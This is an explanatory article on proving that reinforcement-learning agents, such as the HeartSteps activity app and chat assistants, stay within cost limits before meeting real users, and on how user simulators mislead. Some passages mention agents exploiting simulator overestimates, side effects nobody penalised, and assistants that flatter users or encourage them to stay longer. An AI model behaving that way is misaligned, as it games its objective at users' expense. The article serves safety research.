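# Safety guarantees for reinforcement-learning agents before they interact with real users

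## Stating what has to be shown before the agent meets users

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. At each step, the agent observes a state, the variables that describe its current situation, and picks an action. It then receives a reward, a number that records how well things turned out, and observes a new state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, and most policies assign a probability to every available action instead of selecting a single one. The environment is whatever responds to the agent's actions, and for some agents its most important part is a person.

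HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk, is a well-documented case. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that decides five times a day whether to send an activity suggestion. Its state includes the person's location, the temperature, recent step counts and a count of past suggestions that gives less weight to older ones. Its reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The agent learns from how the person responds, whether they walk, ignore the phone or grow tired of it.

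Other agents have the same structure. A tutoring program chooses the next exercise, a recommender chooses an item to show, a chat assistant chooses the words of its reply, and a robot in a shared workspace chooses its next arm movement while somebody stands beside it. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that trial and error is limited in such settings because each experiment affects a person, who may be harmed, feel burdened or stop using the system.

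### Why training starts in a simulator

Developers therefore let the agent make its early mistakes on a user simulator, a program that is fitted to records of real people and generates reactions to the agent's actions. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give two reasons for training this way. An agent in simulation can try unsafe policies without hurting anyone, whereas one in the real environment has to visit harmful states to learn to avoid them. Simulated experience is also often orders of magnitude cheaper and faster to collect.

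Health app teams also have a practical reason to make their design choices before a trial begins. According to Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, each deployment costs too much for a team to compare every design choice on live users. They add that the algorithm has to run without manual changes once a trial begins, because unplanned changes would compromise the results. The team behind ADAPT, a nine-month physical-activity trial scheduled to begin in autumn 2026, compared its candidate algorithms on a simulator calibrated with data from an earlier trial (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*).

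Simulation can be enough. The survey by Gazi and colleagues describes an agent that beat champion human players of the racing game Gran Turismo after training entirely in simulation. Its simulator was very faithful, and the rules of the race did not change. Designers of systems for people usually have neither a faithful simulator nor fixed rules. Real people may respond differently from the simulator to the same actions. Because of this difference, called the simulator gap, a policy can stay within its safety limit in simulation and exceed it with the first real user.

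### Reward, cost and limit

"Safe" has at least four meanings in this literature, by the count of Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*. It can mean that an agent performs consistently when conditions vary, that it keeps within stated constraints, that it pursues the objective its designers really had in mind, or that a human can step in and stop it. The formal work discussed here mostly concerns constraints, and its standard vehicle is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that bears on what happens next. "Constrained" means that the designer records harm as a separate number, the cost, and caps it:

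$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\Big]\le \ell$$

Here π is the policy, H is the number of decisions, r and c are the reward and cost at each decision, and ℓ is the cost limit. The expectation E averages over all the randomness in which user arrives, how they react, and which actions the policy samples. A policy is safe if its expected total cost is at most ℓ, and unsafe otherwise.

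Subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward does not rule the harm out, because an agent will still cause it if doing so gains enough reward elsewhere. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) compares a penalty with a constraint in a detailed metabolic simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the insulin dose before a meal. A conventional algorithm whose objective penalised dangerously low blood sugar often proposed policies that made it more common. An algorithm that treated low blood sugar as a constraint never did so in 200 simulated trials. These results show that a penalty term alone gives no assurance. They come from a simulator, however, and they do not isolate the effect of separating harm from reward, because the second algorithm also had a statistical test that the first lacked.

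In an invented example, an app decides twice a day for 12 weeks whether to send an activity prompt, which makes 168 decisions per person. A prompt that arrives while the person is driving has a cost of 1, and everything else has a cost of 0. The cost limit is 0.5 per person over the 12 weeks. The harm is drawn from a real system, HeartSteps, which withholds its suggestion whenever sensors indicate that the person might be driving.

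Many formulations discount later costs, multiplying each by a factor slightly below 1 for every decision that has passed. That would be a mistake for this app because, at a factor of 0.99, a driving prompt at the last decision would count less than a fifth as much as one at the first, though the road is just as dangerous in week 12. The formulation in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits better because it sums costs over a fixed number of decisions without discounting.

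### The forms a guarantee can take

A safety guarantee is a proved statement that a policy stays within a stated limit, with a stated probability, under stated assumptions. The limit can take several forms, which differ a good deal in strength. C is the total cost that one person incurs over the 168 decisions.

| Form of limit | Condition | Meaning for the app |
|---|---|---|
| On the average | E[C] ≤ 0.5 | 1,000 users receive 500 driving prompts at most, on average |
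| For every subgroup | E[C given group g] ≤ 0.5 for each listed g | The same average holds among, say, delivery drivers |
| On rare severe outcomes | P(C ≥ 3) ≤ 0.01 | At most 1 user in 100 receives three or more |
| On ever entering the state | P(C ≥ 1) ≤ 0.05 | At most 1 user in 20 receives even one |
| Never | P(C = 0) = 1 | Nobody receives one |

Research most often uses the limit on the average, largely because it has the same mathematical structure as the reward and so fits existing algorithms. But an agent can easily meet this limit while concentrating the risk on a few users. If the limit allows 500 driving prompts among 1,000 users, that could mean one each for 500 people, or ten each for 50 delivery drivers and none for anyone else.

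A subgroup limit rules out the second pattern. The standard formulation in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) allows several costs, each with its own limit, so one cost can count driving prompts to everybody and another only those to delivery drivers. Thomas and colleagues give a real example of a group-level constraint, though in prediction rather than reinforcement learning. Using data on 43,303 students, they required that the average error in predicted grades differ between men and women by no more than 0.05 grade points, with roughly 95 percent probability. Standard methods overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's, with a gap far above that limit. Such a constraint protects only groups that someone has thought to list and whose members are recorded.

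A guarantee against rare severe outcomes should limit their probability, because they barely change an average. If one user in 1,000 received 100 driving prompts, the average per user would rise by only 0.1.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), who compare seven types of constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state an inequality that connects two of the rows. The probability of entering an unsafe state at least once can never exceed the expected number of visits to it:

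$$P(C\ge 1)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[C]$$

So a proof that the average is at most 0.05 also proves that at most 5 percent of users ever receive a driving prompt, while a proof that it is at most 0.5 shows only that at most 50 percent do. Limiting the share of users who receive a prompt does little to limit the average. If 5 percent of users receive at least one, those users might receive 168 each, for an average of 8.4 across all users. Even a cap of 0.3 percent per decision allows an expected total of 0.504 over 168 decisions, which exceeds the app's limit.

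No number of records can establish by itself that the app will never prompt someone who is driving. Even if 300 people complete the 12 weeks without a single driving prompt, the true chance per person could still be 1 percent, since a run of 300 clean results would then occur about one time in twenty. Thomas and colleagues say that nobody can, in general, guarantee that a machine-learning system will never misbehave. A designer can, however, control the agent's output, for instance with a shield, a component that checks each action and replaces any outside a permitted set. A shield can guarantee that the app never sends a prompt while its sensor reads "driving", but not that the sensor is correct.

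### Two guarantees for the app

Suppose the operator already uses a baseline policy that is accepted as safe, and a candidate policy, newly trained in the simulator, has been proposed for release. Two guarantees for the candidate might read as follows.

The **average guarantee** is that, with probability at least 95 percent over the draw of the test records, the candidate's expected number of driving prompts per person over 168 decisions is at most 0.5 (E[C] ≤ 0.5).

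The **per-person guarantee** is that, with probability at least 95 percent over the draw of the test records, at most 5 percent of people receive one or more driving prompts over 168 decisions. The 5 percent limit is written P(C ≥ 1) ≤ 0.05, where C is the number of driving prompts a person receives over those decisions.

Both guarantees assume that new users come from the same population as the people in the records and react as those people did, and that the records correctly show who was driving. Each guarantee also involves two kinds of chance. The first is variation among people and their days, which is part of the limit. The second is the chance that the test drew an unrepresentative set of records.

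The same candidate can satisfy one guarantee and fail the other. Suppose a tenth of decision times fall while the person is driving, the phone's sensor misses one driving moment in twenty, and the policy sends a prompt half the time when the sensor reports no driving. The chance of a driving prompt at each decision is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.0025. Over 168 decisions the expected total is 0.42, which is within the limit. But if the misses are independent, the chance of at least one driving prompt is 1 − 0.9975¹⁶⁸, about 34 percent, nearly seven times what the per-person guarantee allows. To meet that guarantee without changing anything else, the sensor could miss only about one driving moment in 165.

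In practice, missed detections would probably be concentrated among people whose phones are bad at detecting driving. Fewer people would then receive a prompt while driving, but each of them would receive more, and the average would still be 0.42.

### A guarantee about the training procedure and one about the policy

Much of the theory of safe reinforcement learning concerns how a policy is produced. SPiDR, a recent training method, uses many randomised versions of a simulator and penalises the agent for visiting states where the versions' predictions differ. Its guarantee holds only for the environments the designer assumed. Tangri and Calliess object that such a guarantee applies to the training procedure and establishes nothing definite about the individual policy in the actual environment. If real users behave in a way that none of the simulators covers, the policy may break its safety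 limit even though the theorem is still true.

One way to check a candidate policy's safety is to freeze it and test it on records that the baseline policy has collected from the real environment, a technique known as off-policy evaluation. The test passes an unsafe candidate with no more than a chosen probability. If the candidate was trained in a simulator, the simulator's accuracy does not affect this error rate, but a poor simulator produces candidates that need more data to pass or never pass.

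A third position puts the test inside the algorithm. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *a* Seldonian, after a character of Isaac Asimov's, if it satisfies

$$P\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

where D is the data, a(D) the policy that the algorithm returns, g a measure of undesirable behaviour that is above zero when the policy is unacceptable, and δ the tolerated failure rate. The condition defines which algorithms are acceptable, and the designer has to prove it before anyone applies the algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) takes the scheme to language models, with the expected harmfulness of responses as the quantity to bound. Part of the data serves to choose a candidate and the rest to test it, and if the test cannot establish safety the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" in place of a model.

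Setting δ = 0.05 means that each run of the algorithm has at most a 5 percent chance of releasing an unsafe policy, but the chance that a released policy is unsafe can be higher. Suppose 1,000 teams run such an algorithm on problems where every candidate is unsafe. Up to 50 of them may see a policy pass, and every policy that passes is unsafe. The guarantee still holds because it covers all 1,000 runs, not just the 50 that end in a release. A test on a frozen candidate has the same limitation, since it bounds how often unsafe policies pass, while the number of unsafe policies tested depends on the quality of the training.

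Some guarantees are weaker still, because they bound only an average over possible data sets. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator declare a risk tolerance, then limits how far the new policy may depart from a safe one so that the expected loss stays within that tolerance. The expectation is taken over the draw of the calibration data as well as over what happens afterwards. In the app example, a procedure that produced a policy with an expected cost of 0.2 nine times out of ten, and 3.0 the tenth time, would average 0.48 and meet the limit of 0.5. It would fail a guarantee that the policy meets the limit with 95 percent probability. An operator who releases many policies may reasonably accept the average, but it is harder to defend for one who releases a single policy to patients.

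There may also be no single policy to certify, because agents for health apps often continue to learn after release. ADAPT plans to give each of 75 participants their own policy and update it weekly for 36 weeks. That makes more than 2,000 policies, nearly all of which depend on data not yet collected. A test of one frozen policy covers at most the first of these. For the later policies, the operator needs either a result about the learning procedure or a new test for every update.

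### Choosing the cost

Every guarantee so far depends on a cost function that someone has already chosen. For some harms, choosing one is as easy as Thomas and colleagues make it look. The person who sets the constraint only needs to recognise the bad outcome in a record, not know in advance how often a given policy causes it. They can then score the record 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if not. Low blood sugar can be scored this way, as can a false claim in a medical answer, which Prinster and colleagues use as a loss.

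Even an easy cost requires judgement about how large it should be and where to set its limit. In the app, a prompt that the driver never notices and a prompt that causes a crash both cost 1. The limit can be absolute, like the app's 0.5, or relative to current practice. The diabetes algorithm, for example, guaranteed only that, with high probability, low blood sugar would be no more common than under the initial policy. With a relative limit, the operator doesn't have to name an acceptable number of injuries, but the limit permits whatever harm the baseline policy already does.

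Other harms are harder to capture in a cost function, some because they appear late. In the first HeartSteps study, people who had recently received many suggestions responded less to the next one and were less active afterwards. In one path of the causal diagram behind ADAPT, which domain experts drew up, a badly timed suggestion makes the app seem less useful to a person the following week and worsens their feelings about exercise the week after that. If the diagram is right, a cost function that counts reactions within the hour would miss this harm, and so would a one-week pilot.

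Some harms cannot be observed directly. Liu and colleagues cannot observe whether a participant finds the app useful, so they estimate it from page views, wristband wear and survey responses, on the working assumption that people who leave surveys unanswered do so because the app has become a burden. This assumption is sensible but may be wrong for some participants. The problem is worse in the driving example. If the app records its costs with the same sensor that it uses to withhold prompts, the records omit every moment the sensor misses, and the recorded cost is exactly zero while the true expected cost is 0.42. Dropout also distorts the total. A person who deletes the app in week 2 can incur no further cost, so a policy that drives people away may look safer than one that keeps them.

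Dependence on a chat assistant is a possible harm, but researchers dispute whether the agent causes it. Surveys find associations, but the direction of cause is unclear. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a study of 123 users of the companion app Replika in which those who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Huang and colleagues followed 3,843 adolescents over two time points and found that those with anxiety or depression were more likely to become dependent later, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

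In a randomised trial, 981 people used different versions of a chatbot for 28 days, and heavier voluntary use was associated with worse outcomes. But the trial assigned only the version, and people chose how much to use it. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* objects that the analysis modelled final loneliness adjusted for initial loneliness, rather than the change itself, so lonelier people may simply have used the chatbot more. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reports that effects also seem to vary with the person and the kind of use. A designer who included long daily use in the agent's cost function would therefore penalise the agent partly for the users it attracts, and might withdraw it from people it helps. Leaving dependence out of the cost function assigns it zero cost, which the evidence supports no better.

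It is even harder to judge whether a change in someone's beliefs is a harm. When a recommender has gradually shifted a user's political views, the obvious person to ask is the user, who may now judge the shift by the new views.

Designers also leave some harms off the list because they don't anticipate them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase because the vase is in its path and nobody thought to penalise breaking it. A designer can add a penalty for the vase, but a large environment contains too many such objects to list, and Thomas and colleagues expressly exclude from their framework any behaviour that the user never considered. The invented app, for example, assigns no penalty to a prompt that sends a person with a heart condition out for a walk in a heatwave.

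## Building a simulator from records of real people

A user simulator produces only the reactions its builders have modelled. If they haven't modelled heat exhaustion, an agent can send simulated people walking in a heatwave without penalty. After choosing which reactions to model, the builders collect records of real people, fit models of how those people respond, add variation between people and run the models forward. They then compare the results with records they held back from fitting.

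The simulator for ADAPT, the physical-activity trial, is a recent and well-documented example. It generates step counts, feelings about exercise, survey answers, and use of the app and wristband. It doesn't generate injuries, because Liu and colleagues built it to compare learning algorithms by how much they improve people's feelings about exercise. Anyone who wanted to use it to test a limit on injuries would first have to add injuries to the simulation.

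### Collecting the records

The records come from an earlier trial in which heart patients in rehabilitation used the HeartSteps app for 12 weeks. Twice a day, the app sent or withheld an activity suggestion with equal probability. Researchers call this a micro-randomised trial because it randomises every decision instead of assigning each person to a group once. The randomisation makes moments with and without a suggestion alike on average, so a difference in the number of steps patients then take can be attributed to the suggestion.

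By late July 2026, 43 people had completed the 12 weeks. Liu and colleagues excluded eight for having too little wristband data, no weekly surveys or no daily surveys. They excluded another seven whose feelings about exercise were already near the top of the seven-point scale, since the new system is meant for people with room to improve, which left 28. The first exclusion matters more for safety because people who almost never wear the band, or who skip every daily or every weekly survey, may well join the new trial, and none of the 28 models is based on anyone like them. The simulator also includes nobody who left the earlier trial early.

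The new trial will measure some things differently, so the team had to use substitutes:

- The new trial will record active minutes, for which the simulator uses step counts.
- It will ask people each morning how they expect their next activity to feel. The earlier trial asked in the evening, so the team treats each evening's answer as the next morning's.
- Its short weekly survey will ask whether "being active" is enjoyable, whereas the earlier one asked how "exercise" feels.

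These substitutes are reasonable but imperfect. Cycling adds active minutes but few steps, and a keen gardener may enjoy being active but dislike exercise.

### Fitting a model to each person

The model for the number of steps in the four hours after a decision has, in simplified form, three parts:

$$\text{steps}_i = b_i(s) + a\,e_i(s) + \text{noise}$$

Here i is the person, s is their situation, and a is 1 if the app sends a suggestion and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline b is what the person would do anyway, and e is the effect of the suggestion. Both are weighted sums of features such as yesterday's steps, the time of day and the number of recent suggestions. (The model uses the logarithm of the step count.)

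Each person has about 25 weights to estimate, and nobody contributes more than 168 decisions, so Liu and colleagues fit everyone's weights together. Each person's weight is a common value plus a personal deviation, and the fewer records a person has, the closer the estimate stays to the common value. This technique, called partial pooling, preserves differences between people where the data support them, but it makes people with few records look more typical than they may be.

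The team fits a separate model for each participant of how helpful that person finds the app, and some of these models are fitted to very little data. Two of the 28 participants rated the app's helpfulness only once in 11 weekly check-ins, and one rating cannot show how a person's ratings change.

Before fitting the simulator, the team shifts the starting values of some weights in the direction that its causal diagram implies. For example, the effect of a suggestion on steps starts slightly positive, and the effect of many recent suggestions starts slightly negative. Fitting can change these values if there is enough data, but where data are sparse, the weights stay close to where they started. If simulated people walk less after too many suggestions, that may partly reflect the team's expectations.

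### Running the simulator and checking it

To simulate one trial, the team draws 75 participants from the 28 fitted models, with replacement, so most models appear more than once. Copies of the same model follow the same rules but receive different random noise, which the simulator resamples from the model's errors on the records of the person it was fitted to. At each decision, the agent chooses whether to send a suggestion, and the simulator generates the steps and app use that follow. At the end of the week, it also generates a new score for feelings about exercise. These results become part of the situation at later decisions.

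The records cover 12 weeks and the simulated trial lasts 36, so the team had to prevent small errors from building up. The simulator keeps continuous quantities such as step counts within the range found in the records. Each fitted model must also be stable, so a fall in perceived usefulness one week leads to a smaller fall the next. In a test, all 8,400 simulated runs finished with finite values. However, both restrictions exclude bad outcomes that could occur in reality. If a policy made people feel worse than anyone in the earlier trial, the simulator would show no more harm than the worst case on record. It also cannot represent people whose disengagement leads them to disengage further and further.

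For the main check, the team replayed each participant's actual sequence of suggestions 100 times and calculated the share of real measurements that fell within the middle 95 percent of simulated values. That share averaged 92.7 percent for weekly feelings about exercise, 89.9 percent for steps, and 97.7 percent for a group of three measures: whether people opened the app, wore the band and completed the daily survey.

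These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The team had fitted the models to the same measurements, so the check shows that the simulator can reproduce its training data. A stricter check would leave some people, or everyone's last few weeks, out of the fitting and then predict the missing measurements. Wide intervals also contain most real measurements whether or not the model is accurate. The 97.7 percent figure is almost uninformative because all three measures are yes-or-no outcomes. The interval includes both answers unless nearly all 100 runs agree, so a real measurement can hardly fall outside it.

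### What the 2022 guidelines ask for

*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes what a simulated test bed should contain. Its case study is Oralytics, an app that sends messages to encourage toothbrushing.

One research team recommends first building a base simulator that matches the existing data as closely as possible in the average outcome, the variation between people and each person's day-to-day variation. Their brushing data came from 32 people over 28 days. A single model for everybody produced too little variation, so they fitted a separate model to each person, choosing whichever of three model types had the smallest error. The simulated users then missed 40 percent of brushing sessions, compared with 38 percent in the records.

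The team next needs several variants of the simulator, each representing a concern such as large differences between people or responses that drift over time. The Oralytics team used four, which combined steady or drifting behaviour with message effects that were either shared across users or specific to each one. The team extrapolated the drift by fitting a trend to 28 days of data and extending it over a ten-week study. Developers should then run every candidate algorithm in every variant, under the real system's data delays and computing limits, and report results for the worse-off users as well as the average.

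Under the guidelines, developers should ask experts for a range of plausible effects for actions that nobody has tried. This was essential for Oralytics because the earlier study had sent no messages. Trella and colleagues made the effect of a message about as large as the average effect of ordinary features such as the time of day. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but it gives no evidence about whether messages do harm, because the simulator includes only the harms that developers build into it.

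*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025), which calls such a test bed a digital twin, adds missing and late data to the list of things to vary. The ADAPT simulator includes missing survey answers but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, does not fully reproduce late data. The team also varied how much the suggestions help. In the fitted version, a near-ideal policy improves on never sending anything by about half a standard deviation of a person's own random variation. They built one version with a weaker benefit and another with a stronger one. Only one of the five learning algorithms did better than sending suggestions at random, and its advantage was clear only in the version with the stronger benefit.

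Trella and colleagues also found a problem they could not solve. An agent usually starts with estimates from earlier data, and if the simulator was built from the same data, those estimates already contain much of what the agent is supposed to learn. In their early tests, such agents performed well without learning much. The ADAPT team addresses this by leaving one person out. When the agent is tested on a simulated copy of participant 7, for example, its starting estimates come only from the other 27 people. The team also resets the agent's initial estimates of a suggestion's value to zero and makes them much less certain. These changes do not test the simulator itself, which still includes a model fitted to participant 7, and partial pooling has already made that model resemble those of the other 27.

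### Simulators for recommenders and chat assistants

A company that runs a recommender usually already has much of a simulator. Its production model, trained on a very large number of real reactions, predicts how likely a user is to watch or click on an item. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a framework that reuses existing recommendation models as simulators. The agent shows an item, and the simulator draws a reaction from the predicted probabilities and adds it to the user's history before the agent chooses the next item.

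The method needs few resources and avoids the shortage of data that limits health apps. But the production model was trained mainly on reactions to items that earlier recommenders showed, so its predictions for other items are extrapolations. Training an agent on the simulator makes errors in these predictions more harmful, because an agent that searches for items with high predicted watch rates will also find those whose rates the model overestimates. A model trained to predict the next click also may not represent how weeks of recommendations change what a person wants.

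For a chat assistant, the simulator has to write the user's side of the conversation, so developers use a second language model. One approach is to prompt a general-purpose model with a description of a person, their goal and perhaps their mood, and ask for that person's next message. This requires no records, and the model can reply to anything the assistant does, including things no assistant has done before. But the reply depends on the model's general training and the developer's description, and there may be no data showing that real users would answer that way.

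The other approach is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a narrower set of examples, in this case real conversations. The developer trains the model to predict what the user wrote, given everything said so far, and can also train it to predict when the user leaves. This ties the simulated user to actual behaviour, but the recorded users were talking to a particular assistant. If that assistant never flattered users or never encouraged them to stay longer, the conversations contain no reactions to such behaviour.

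### Two simulators that fit the same records

The same limit applies to every kind of simulator. Let π_b be the policy that was in use when the records were made, and let P be the simulator's probability for the next state. The probability that the simulator gives to one person's records, starting from their first state, is

$$\prod_t \pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)\;P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The product includes only the actions that the old policy took. If the old policy never took some action in some state, the builder can change P for that combination to anything without affecting the fit to the records.

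Suppose the invented activity app has a second cost, equal to 1 on any day when a person strains themselves on a walk. The limit is again 0.5 per person over 12 weeks. The baseline policy has never sent more than one prompt a day, and the candidate would send two every day. In the records, strain occurred on 10 of the 10,000 days without a prompt and on 20 of the 10,000 days with one.

In simulator A, each prompt adds the same risk, so the daily risk with n prompts is 0.001 + 0.001n. Simulator B has an extra term, 0.005n(n − 1), to account for people who are still tired from the morning's walk when the second prompt arrives. This term is zero when n is 0 or 1.

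| | Rate in the records | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily risk, no prompt | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Daily risk, one prompt | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Daily risk, two prompts | no data | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Expected cost over 84 days of two prompts | no data | 0.25 | 1.09 |

The candidate is well within the limit in simulator A but at more than double the limit in simulator B. The developer could not tell which simulator is right by testing them on held-out records or by collecting a million more days under the baseline policy. To choose between them, the developer needs either data from days with two prompts or an assumption, such as that a second prompt adds no more risk than the first.

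The ADAPT records are much better in this respect, because randomisation produced many days with two suggestions. They are much less informative about long runs of suggestions. The new agent may send a suggestion with a probability of up to 90 percent, and at that rate a person who is always available would receive all 12 suggestions in about 28 percent of weeks. In the earlier trial, the chance of suggestions at all 12 corresponding times was 1 in 4,096 per week, and the 28 participants contributed only 336 weeks in total. Simulated people's responses to a full week of suggestions are therefore almost entirely extrapolated from weeks with fewer suggestions.

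Two simulators can also differ in the effects they assign to causes that usually occur together. In the ADAPT records, weekly averages of steps and of how pleasant people expected activity to be have a correlation of about 0.9, so it is hard to tell from the data which of them improves feelings about exercise. Liu and colleagues' answer depends largely on the starting values they chose for the two effects. Those values would matter a great deal for a policy that got people to walk more without making walking more pleasant.

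### Hidden causes, missing answers and changed behaviour

Records of every action can still mislead if something unrecorded influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose human coaches decided who got a prompt to walk. Half of their clients were motivated and walked on 60 percent of days, the other half walked on 20 percent, and prompts made no difference to either group. The coaches prompted motivated clients on 80 percent of days and the others on 20 percent. If nobody recorded motivation, the data would show people walking on 52 percent of days with a prompt and 28 percent of days without one. A simulator fitted to these data would predict that prompting everyone every day raises walking to 52 percent of days, but the true figure would remain 40 percent. The simulator would also pass a test on held-back records, because those records reflect the same coaches' decisions.

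Randomising the suggestions removes this problem for their direct effects. But the ADAPT simulator also needs the effects of how much people walked and whether they wore the wristband, which nobody randomised. An illness, for example, could reduce both a person's steps and their enjoyment of exercise. For these effects, the team relies on its causal diagram being right.

Small samples limit what any simulator can show about rare reactions. If 1 person in 20 reacts badly to frequent prompts, a random sample of 28 people has about a 24 percent chance of including none of them. For a reaction found in 1 person in 100, the chance is about 75 percent. Drawing thousands of simulated participants from the same 28 models does not add the missing reactions, although it makes the average result look very precise. This seriously weakens the per-person guarantee, which depends on what happens to the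 most vulnerable few percent.

Missing answers can hide harm even to people who are in the sample. Three of the 28 ADAPT participants completed only about 8 percent of their daily surveys. The team attributes skipped weekly surveys to the burden of using the app, so it assumes they give no further information about how the person feels about exercise. If people skip the survey in weeks when exercise felt awful, the simulator will make them feel better about exercise than they really did, and the answers that would reveal the error will be missing.

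Finally, people may respond to a policy as a whole. When suggestions arrive at random, people can't learn a pattern from their timing. If an agent sends them mostly in the morning, people may begin to wait for the suggestion before they go out, or silence their phones until lunch. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, which holds that a relationship estimated under one policy can fail to hold under another because people adjust.

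Ghosh and colleagues, who have run several such systems, warn that models from one deployment may fail in the next because the participants, the technology or the social setting differ. In the earlier ADAPT trial, the app also sent morning messages and planning prompts at random. The new trial will instead combine its suggestions with a separate programme for motivation. It will also last three times as long, so the records contain no data for the simulator's last 24 weeks.

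## Comparing simulated users with real ones

A simulator can reproduce its own records and still mispredict how people will treat a new agent. A more direct check is to give one agent the same tasks with real and simulated users, then compare the results. Two studies from 2026 did this for customer service. A third trained chat assistants on different simulators and let people choose between the assistants. In all three, the simulated users are language models that write the user's messages, so the results don't apply to simulators of step counts or viewing habits. Developers of those simulators could make the same comparisons.

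### One agent with 451 people and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses τ-bench, a common test for customer-service agents. Each of its 165 tasks gives a customer a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent can search and change a database, and must follow the company's rules. A language model normally plays the customer, and afterwards a program checks whether the database is in the correct state.

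The team kept the tasks and the agent, GPT-5.2, but replaced the simulated customer with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through a platform for paid online studies and collected three conversations per task, each from a separate group. Every participant played the customer described in the instructions and then rated the agent. The team also ran 31 language models as customers on the same tasks. With three groups of people, they could measure how closely people match one another, which is a realistic ceiling for any simulator.

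They summarise the comparison in the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four scores describe what users do in the conversation:

- communication style, such as politeness and message length
- information, meaning how much users reveal and how early
- clarification, meaning how often they ask questions or sound unsure
- reaction to errors, such as frustration, accusations and changes of plan

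Each of these four is itself an average over several measurements. If M is the simulator's value for one measurement and H the human value, the score is

$$\text{Dice}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

The score is 100 when the two values are equal and 0 when only one of them is zero. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages and people were polite in 15.3 percent of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0 percent of people's, which gives a score of about 7.

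The fifth score measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent match the ratings people gave the same conversations. The sixth depends on the simulator's calibration error, which measures how well it predicts the agent's success. The team sorts the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculates

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|p_{\text{sim}}(b)-p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|$$

Here n_b of the N tasks are at level b, and the two p's are the agent's success rates at that level with simulated users and with real users. The sixth score is 100 × (1 − ECE).

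| Score | People against other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 | 30.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 | 80.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 | 67.4 |
| Prediction of success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 | 86.0 |
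| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 simulators at 76.0, well below the 92.7 that people scored when compared with other people. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. The much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

The best simulator depends on what a developer wants to measure, which is why Zhou and colleagues report the six scores separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked near the bottom of the index, largely because it doesn't write like a customer, but it predicted the agent's success rate with real users as well as one group of people predicted the rate with another. A developer who only wanted to know how often the agent succeeds would do better with it than with the top-ranked simulator.

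The behavioural scores also mostly compare averages. A simulator in which every customer is slightly annoyed can get a perfect score for frustration even if a few real customers are furious and the rest are calm. That would be a serious fault in a safety test, because the furious customers may be the ones an agent treats worst.

### An easier customer than the real one

The simulated customers were too cooperative. They wrote full, polite sentences and gave most of the relevant details at once. When something went wrong, they tended to suggest an alternative instead of complaining. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1 percent of its messages, compared with 8.4 percent for people.

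In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The simulated customer gave a name and postcode in a complete sentence, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. The real customer typed only a name and postcode, ran into an authentication error, couldn't say which order it was, and took eight turns.

The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with real people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the easiest. Tests with such simulators could easily miss harmful behavior as well as failed tasks. Suppose a person with a heart condition asks a chat assistant for an exercise plan. If a simulated user mentions the condition in the first message, the assistant will look careful, but a real user may mention it only if asked.

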